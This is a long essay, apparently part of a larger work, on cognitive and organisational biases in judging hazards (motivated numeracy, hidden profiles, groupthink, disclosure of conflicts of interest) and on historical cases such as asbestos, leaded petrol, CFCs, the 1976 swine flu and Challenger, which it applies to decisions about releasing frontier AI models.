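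AI researchers are unusually good with numbers, which might protect them from motivated reasoning or might help them find excuses. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this by asking 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of a fictional study. Some people saw a study of a skin cream and others a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun problem:

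| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

In one version of the table that Kahan and colleagues showed participants, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so gun control was associated with less crime. A reader who compares only 223 with 107 could easily conclude that gun control increases crime. Half the participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

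Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. People who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun problem, people did better when the right answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among those with weak numerical skills and 45 points among those with strong skills. Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled people do the harder calculation only when the easy answer is unwelcome.

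The finding that skill widens disagreement has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) gave the same kind of problem to 2,355 Americans, using gun control and four other political topics. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but this gap was no wider among more numerate people. On gun control, the gap was 2 points for the more numerate half and 19 points for the less numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance.

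Before this, one independent team had reproduced the original result in Australia, six had failed to reproduce it, and three had obtained mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, found political bias among 746 Western Europeans but no extra polarisation among the most numerate. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant political differences when they asked 1,114 people about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

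Some of the bias may also be sensible. A person who has read ten good studies on gun control has reason to distrust an eleventh that contradicts them. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they had believed beforehand, but accounting for those beliefs reduced the gap only from 9.3 points to 8.1. So mathematical ability should help AI researchers read evidence about risk correctly, but it probably won't remove the influence of their side.

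### What groups leave unsaid

A group can make a bad decision even when no member has a stake in it. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83% of groups chose the best one. In another version, the four members together had all the information, but each saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, so he looked worse than a rival. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Only 24% of these groups chose the best candidate.

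Imagine three managers meeting to decide whether to release an AI model. All three know two reasons to release it: a rival is about to launch, and customers are waiting. There are also three reasons to delay, but each manager knows only one of them. The first has seen a test in which the model gave dangerous chemical advice, the second knows that hackers could steal the model, and the third knows that its monitoring software keeps crashing. If all the reasons are equally important, the managers should delay, by three reasons to two. But each manager knows two reasons to release and only one to delay, so they all arrive at the meeting in favour of release.

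Discussion may not correct this. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the probability that the group hears it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 30%, each reason to release has a 66% chance of coming up, and each reason to delay has only a 30% chance. A manager would see that the case for delay is stronger only if she heard both of the reasons she lacks, and the chance of that is 9%. The managers are more likely to repeat what they all know and grow more confident.

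Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Sharing all the information may not be enough. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it after reading the rest.

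This problem arises even without structural secrecy, since the managers in the example are equals in the same room. If they also owned shares, they might mention the reasons to release more readily than the reasons to delay. A hidden profile also arises when a regulator meets a company's experts. Both sides are likely to discuss the published test results they have all read, and an unpublished result may never come up even though nobody is hiding it.

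### Silence taken for agreement

In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. If students in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Only 10% of students reported the smoke when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

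One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately have doubts but take each other's silence as a sign that nobody else does. James Westphal and Michael Bednar found signs of it in a 2005 study that surveyed outside directors of American companies. Directors who were worried about a failing strategy underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried too, which made them less likely to speak up.

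The first person to voice a doubt risks looking foolish or disloyal. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and they went along with it 37% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, people made about a quarter as many errors. If ten employees will each voice a doubt only after somebody else has, none of them will speak, but if one of them is willing to speak first, the other nine will too.

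Owning shares makes it harder for an employee to be the first to raise a safety concern, because delaying a release may cost her and her colleagues money. A regulator may then hear the same reassurance from ten experts who share this incentive and count it as ten independent opinions.

#### Groupthink

Critics of AI companies often call this kind of silence groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in 1972 to describe how close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve their unity. He based the theory on case histories such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He mostly chose decisions that had ended badly, so hindsight could easily have influenced his accounts of them.

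The direct evidence for groupthink is weak. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that groups considered more solutions when their leader encouraged open discussion, but that how close-knit they were made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found much the same in 1992 when they analysed historical accounts of political decisions, including Janis's own cases. A 1993 review by Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller found little support for the full theory. Research on hidden profiles and conformity gives better reason to worry about an AI company's meetings, and those effects don't depend on the staff being close.

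### Remedies

Telling people about these biases does little. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that students who learned about the bias in the motorcycle case expected their opponents to have it but thought themselves immune. Spamann reminded some of his students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but this had no detectable effect. Stark and Milyavsky cite a German experiment in which an offer of 100 euros for an accurate prediction didn't help either.

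Babcock and colleagues had more success when they asked people to list the weaknesses of their own case. Only 1 of the 23 pairs given this instruction failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 pairs without it. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award fell from $21,783 to $4,676. In Stark and Milyavsky's study of 468 law students, a similar instruction reduced the bias in students' predictions but not in their views of what was fair. An earlier study of practising lawyers with real cases found no benefit, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in the outcome. AI staff deciding on a real release may resemble the lawyers more than the students.

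#### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest, a popular remedy, can increase the bias it is meant to counter. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by having people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose that incentive. The people they advised discounted the disclosed advice, but by too little, and made higher estimates than people who weren't told about the conflict.

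Advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel that fair warning permits it. Cain's dissertation examined this psychology further, including which organisations might make the problem better or worse. Disclosure seems to work better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein in 2014, knowing they would have to disclose a conflict led many advisers to avoid it.

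An AI company's safety staff can't easily do that if shares are part of their pay. A regulator who learns that the staff own shares still doesn't know whether to double the staff's estimate of the risk or multiply it by ten.

#### Pre-mortems and assigned dissent

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the method, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

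In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague tested pre-mortems directly by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. Pre-mortems reduced confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing pros and cons. The experiment didn't show that people became better at telling good plans from bad ones. A pre-mortem may still help with hidden profiles and the penalty for speaking first, since everyone has to write down a problem.

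Another method is to assign a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001 found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who was playing a role. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups were better at solving hidden profiles when their members started with different preferences, even if nobody had started with the right one. An AI company may therefore gain more by including someone who really opposes a release than by asking a supporter to argue against it.

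### Tests on AI researchers

Few of these experiments have involved people who make decisions about AI. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues came close in 2021, when they asked authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to estimate their chances of acceptance. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted only about 25% of papers. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the authors' stake in their papers from other causes of overconfidence. It does show that AI researchers can badly misjudge their own work in a field they know well.

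Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised trial at another large AI conference, ICML, in 2020. They varied whether a supporter or a critic of a paper opened the reviewers' discussion, and found no evidence that the other reviewers followed the first speaker. Each reviewer had written a separate review before the discussion began, which may have protected them from this influence. A company could ask for separate written assessments before a meeting about a release.

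## How the hazards of asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs were recognised

Experiments on judgement usually last an hour or two, but people may take decades to recognise a real hazard. The European Environment Agency, an advisory body of the European Union, published two volumes of such histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. The hazards covered include asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. People who took part in the events wrote or co-wrote all three accounts. David Gee had visited asbestos factories as a trade union's safety adviser, Herbert Needleman had fought the lead industry over his own research, and Joe Farman had helped discover the ozone hole. They knew the subject at first hand, but they wrote with hindsight and had been on the side that prevailed.

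### Asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral whose fibres resist fire. Mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs. The government printed her findings in an annual report that circulated widely among politicians. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody refuted her findings, but officials ignored them, along with two similar reports in 1909 and 1910.

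In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said that the nine people who had started work with him in an asbestos factory were all dead. Murray added that factories now took more care with dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked whether the nine had died. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

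Britain first surveyed asbestos workers' health in the late 1920s. Two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter. The disease was more common among those employed longer, rising from none of those with less than four years in the job to 66% of those with 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the survey left out workers who had already quit through illness. The government introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

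Evidence linking asbestos to cancer followed. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a large asbestos manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. Among those with at least 20 years of exposure, he found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and he published the result in 1955 although the company's directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. For some of the victims, the only contact had been playing on waste dumps as children. Britain's 1969 asbestos rules still took no account of cancer. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, and the United States banned chrysotile, the last type it still imported, in 2024.

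The warning failed mainly because the people who received it did not act. Their inaction before 1930 looks like a blind spot, since officials had Deane's report and never considered it. By the 1950s, Turner Brothers' directors knew of the danger and tried to hide it. Other defenders of asbestos had considered the risk but misjudged it. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered, for example by preventing fires.

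### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a warning sent to the US Public Health Service in 1922 by a chemistry professor who expected lead dust to settle on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about it, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data, though he was confident that the average street would be free of lead. The companies sold the additive as "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their advertising.

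In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of one another, the first after hallucinations and paranoia. Another 35 had severe symptoms, and at least six more workers had died at two other sites. The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

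A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not do so, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

Much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the lead industry funded. He held that leaded petrol should stay on sale unless someone showed that it harmed the public. To look for harm, he compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, whom he called unexposed even though they breathed the same air. Suppose that 30% of the handlers fall ill, compared with 25% of their colleagues and only 5% of people who have never been near the factory. Kehoe's comparison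 would show a difference of 5 percentage points when the real effect was 25. He later found lead in farmers in a remote part of Mexico too, and concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, showed that the amount of lead in people's bodies wasn't natural. While working out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in rocks, he had to keep modern lead out of his samples and noticed how much of it there was. Using ice cores, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies, he and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. When Patterson submitted his argument to a journal in 1965, the editor asked Kehoe to review it, and Kehoe recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson later lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

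*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) presents the two men as opposites whose personalities help explain why reform took so long. But catalytic converters also helped to end the use of leaded petrol, because lead ruins them. In 1970, General Motors announced that its new cars would have the converters. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in the use of lead in petrol in 1973, and the courts upheld the order in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

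Needleman's 1979 study found that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQs. The industry dismissed a difference of 5 points as small, but on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by 5 points raises the share below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

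Officials knew of the warning about leaded petrol and held a conference on it, but they did not believe it strongly enough to act without proof. At least one of the industry's supporters did believe it. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, admitted privately in 1925 that he agreed with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body. He had no blind spot about the risk, but he defended leaded petrol anyway because he thought such restrictions would hold back human progress.

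### CFCs

Midgley also recommended CFCs as refrigerants, because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Production began in 1930 and grew enormously in the 1960s. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained the danger. CFCs are so stable that they eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine sets off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

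The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar measures. Farman, in his chapter for the European Environment Agency, calls these the only clearly precautionary measures in the history of CFCs, because governments took them before the evidence was compelling. But manufacturers were soon using more CFCs to make foam. European governments agreed in 1980 to freeze production capacity, which had little effect because most factories were running well below capacity. Du Pont, the largest producer, had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making any CFCs that "reputable evidence" showed to be harmful, but until 1986 it denied that such evidence existed.

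In May 1985, Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over their Antarctic research station was falling steeply every spring, far more than anyone had predicted. Satellite images soon showed that the loss covered the continent. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called it a precautionary measure, while Farman thought events had overtaken the negotiators. The treaty was too weak at first, and governments had to tighten it several times before scientists could expect chlorine to return to its late-1970s level between 2050 and 2060.

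#### The satellite readings

Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, wrote on the blog RealClimate in 2017 that a popular story about the ozone hole, which he himself had often told, was wrong. In that story, NASA's satellites had recorded the hole for years, but the software discarded the low readings as errors and nobody noticed until Farman's paper appeared.

The software did flag the readings. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that it could not reliably process values far outside 200 to 650 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone. But in June 1984, when NASA staff processed the data for the southern spring of 1983, they noticed the problem within hours. They checked the readings against a ground station at the South Pole, which reported normal values about twice as high. The station was wrong, probably because someone had operated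 its instrument incorrectly. New data from the station confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and the team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before Farman's paper was published. Bhartia and McPeters are NASA scientists defending their own colleagues, but Farman also wrote that NASA was already re-examining the suspect readings.

A separate warning did get lost. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. Staff there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the centre in Maryland that ran the instruments. The Maryland centre had not yet processed the data, so it could not have answered at once. But if, in June 1984, its scientists had known about Shanklin's readings, they might have doubted the South Pole station sooner.

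### Why governments acted faster on CFCs

| | Early warning | First national limits | National ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1922 | 1973 | 1996 |
| CFCs in the United States | 1974 | 1977 | 1996 |

The first limits on asbestos came 33 years after the warning about it, those on leaded petrol 51 years after, and those on CFCs only three years after. The comparison makes the CFC case look better than it was, because the gases had been on sale for 44 years before anyone identified the danger. Farman thinks a risk assessment in 1965 would have found no grounds for concern.

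Once scientists had raised the alarm about CFCs, they had several advantages. They could measure the air without a company's permission, and the damage appeared within about a decade. American campaigners had already argued about the ozone layer in a dispute over supersonic aircraft. Thirteen groups of companies made about 75% of the world's CFCs, and they were willing to close old factories if they had time to profit from substitutes.

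Commercial interest had changed for leaded petrol too. General Motors sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, eight years before turning against lead. Needleman recalls a DuPont employee telling him over wine that the company had decided not to spend $100 million on a safer additive because it expected petrol sales to level off. This is only one man's memory, but it fits the pattern. Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world seemed to have escaped the worst of ozone depletion by "good fortune rather than good judgement".

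### Causes that recur

Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos, and a delay that long can make the danger seem to have passed. Suppose a dust takes 30 years to cause cancer and factories halve the dust every ten years. When the first cancers appear, managers can truthfully say that workers now breathe only an eighth as much dust as they did 30 years earlier. It will take another 30 years to learn whether that level is safe, and by then it will have fallen to a sixty-fourth of the original, so managers can say the same thing again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and Murray had made the same mistake in 1906.

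Looking only at survivors can also make a hazard seem smaller than it is. When Gee visited asbestos factories in the 1980s, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, but this group did not include the people asbestos had killed. Deane had described this error in 1898.

Producers often held the evidence. When an asbestos company refused to give the American doctor Irving Selikoff its records, he used a trade union's instead and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with at least 20 years of exposure. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for petrol, had the right to approve drafts of the US government's animal study. CFC producers also funded outside research, but they couldn't prevent others from measuring the atmosphere.

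When evidence is scarce, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. At the 1925 conference, Henderson and other doctors wanted the industry to prove that leaded petrol was safe, while the industry wanted the doctors to prove that it was dangerous. A study of 252 people was too small to prove either. If leaded petrol visibly harmed one person in 200, such a study would have a 28% chance (0.995^252) of finding no victims. The same rate across the United States would mean more than half a million victims. Finding none in the study would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1.2%.

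*More or less precaution?*, one of the closing chapters of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, blames resistance to precaution partly on businesses that would bear its short-term costs. It also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

Experts also looked for harm in the wrong places. Asbestos researchers concentrated on factories, although the builders and insulators who used the product often breathed more dust. The cancer researcher Julian Peto later called this a "stupid mistake". Toxicologists counted deaths and severe brain damage from lead and missed the subtler effects. Ozone scientists expected the earliest losses high above the tropics. The warnings came instead from an inspector without medical training, a geochemist, and a team that had measured Antarctic ozone for decades out of scientific curiosity. These examples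 include only outsiders who turned out to be right, so they don't show that decision-makers should listen to outsiders in general.

### Looking for false alarms

Every case in the 2001 volume is a miss. Its editors asked industry for examples of false alarms but received none that they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a more thorough search. Hansen and Tickner describe that work in the 2013 volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

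They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as excessive regulation, mostly from four books and articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the danger did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where possible, then national reviews, then individual studies. The 88 cases divide as follows.

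| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses, but their method cannot show this, because books by critics of regulation are not a random sample of warnings and nobody counted misses in the same way. The result also depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If all 32 uncertain dangers turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. The definition also excludes the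 MMR scare because no government restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that an imaginary danger could count as real under the criteria. He complained that Hansen and Tickner sometimes counted a danger as real merely because a company had contaminated its own product, or because a study claimed a link that might not be causal. Their list of real dangers does look generous in places, since it includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

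#### The swine flu of 1976

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists also theorised that major epidemics came every 11 years and that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and both theories implied an epidemic soon. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

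One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the flu reappeared. The committee never properly discussed this in its meeting, though some experts say its leading members considered it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. Several scientists who met Ford felt he had already made up his mind, but they voted unanimously for the programme. British researchers then infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

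About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December. By then it had learned of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came. The programme cost over $100 million, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

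A false alarm, like a miss, does not prove that the decision was wrong. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion. Spending $135 million on vaccination would have been worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was only about 2% and vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, or about 4% if it could have prevented half the loss. The stronger criticism is that the committee hardly discussed storing the vaccine, which would have kept most of the protection without harming anyone in a year when no epidemic came.

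### How far AI resembles these hazards

Frontier AI companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone else, just as asbestos companies knew more about their workers' health than outsiders did. Outsiders can test a released model, much as Patterson could measure lead in ice, but they need permission to examine an unreleased one. Most countries also don't require a company to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, so critics bear much of the burden of proof, as critics of leaded petrol did in 1925.

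AI changes much faster than these products did. Asbestos was the same mineral in 1998 as in 1898, so evidence about it could accumulate for a century. If researchers need two years to study the effects of a chatbot and its maker replaces it every six months, the model will be four versions out of date when they publish. The company can then say it has fixed the problem. The latency lacuna can arise here with a delay of two years instead of 40, because it depends on how long the harm takes to show compared with how often the product changes.

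Asbestos and lead also left victims whom doctors could count while there was still time to prevent more. Discrimination by hiring software would leave such evidence if someone collected it, but a sudden loss of control over AI might not. The ozone hole is a closer comparison for catastrophic risk, because scientists had to act on a theory before most of the harm occurred. But they could check their theory by measuring a gas, and nobody can measure as directly how close an AI system is to escaping human control.

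Unlike the directors of Turner Brothers, AI developers have publicly warned about their own products. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments can therefore hardly claim ignorance, though they may still disbelieve the warning or fail to act on it. They have some reason to be suspicious, since a company may benefit from making its technology sound powerful or from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

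A developer that warns of a danger may still be slow to accept evidence of it. Du Pont's 1975 promise let the company decide which evidence was reputable, and it took 11 years to accept any. An AI company that promises to stop if its models prove dangerous, but judges the evidence itself, could be similarly slow.

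## Accident investigations and the drift of organisations towards failure

After a spacecraft, reactor or airliner fails, a government inquiry can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. Few other sources show as clearly what people inside an organisation knew about a danger before the accident. Since the 1970s, researchers have used these inquiries to explain why competent staff miss warnings, and in 2026 two groups applied the resulting theories to AI.

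### Four theories of how disasters happen

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner used official accident reports to argue that trouble usually builds up for years before a disaster. Warnings appear, but people overlook them because they conflict with what the organisation believes about its hazards. Turner called this a failure of foresight. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

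The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unforeseeable. They happen in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear power station is both, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture doesn't disrupt other departments. Even a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, so engineers can't test every combination. If Perrow is right, some disasters involve no blind spot, because no evidence of the particular failure was available beforehand.

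In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance while studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers treated each unexpected fault as a possible danger, analysed it and then classified it as acceptable. Each decision became the standard for judging the next fault. Over several years, they came to tolerate damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

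Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, described a similar process in *Drift into Failure*, but put more weight on competition and scarce money. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 after a large screw assembly in its tail wore out. All 88 people aboard died. The plane's maker had first recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours, but by 1996 the airline was greasing it about every 2,550 hours. Five increases of about 49% each would take the interval from 350 hours to 2,550, and a manager considering any of them after the first could point out that the previous increase had caused no trouble.

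### *Challenger*: a tight schedule and a good record

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reports in *An Accident Rooted in History* that the designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When gas damaged a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, kept flying and later set limits on how much damage they would accept. Flights continued after one ring lost 0.171 inches of rubber in April 1985, more than twice the latest predicted maximum of 0.070 inches.

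NASA was under production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, money or rivals that makes safety work look like delay. It planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990, although the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained its staff, according to *Pressures on the System* by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank at sea, whereas a worn ring cost little.

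The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

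The managers compared the temperatures of the seven flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because the damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. They didn't look at the undamaged flights, although NASA had that data before the launch. When the Presidential Commission included those flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. The evidence is slightly weaker than that, because the commission could choose the dividing temperature after seeing the data.

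#### What 24 successful flights could show

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

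*Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the programme. If the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight is p, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is (1 − p)^24. This is 79% on the engineers' estimate and 99.98% on the managers', so the 24 flights without a loss were only 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right. A person who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first flight should have given the managers' estimate a 56% chance after the 24th.

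The shuttle's first 24 flights, all without a loss, were compatible at the usual 95% level of confidence with any failure rate up to about 12%. It would have taken 299 flights without a loss to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to rule out 1 in 100,000. A single accident is much more informative, because 24 successes followed by a loss are almost 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

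Feynman also compared the managers' figure with the record of other rockets. About 1 in 25 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). He thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design and doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable. But the engineers disagreed among themselves too. Those at the company that made the shuttle's main engines put the chance of an engine causing a failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300.

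The damaged O-rings were a better guide to the shuttle's risk than the number of safe landings. NASA officials had argued that the rings had a safety factor of three, because the damage reached only a third of the depth that would cause a leak. Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if an ordinary load cracks one of its beams a third of the way through, because the beam should not crack at all.

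He suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Only the second explanation would be a blind spot, since the first would be knowing neglect for gain.

### Mistake or calculation

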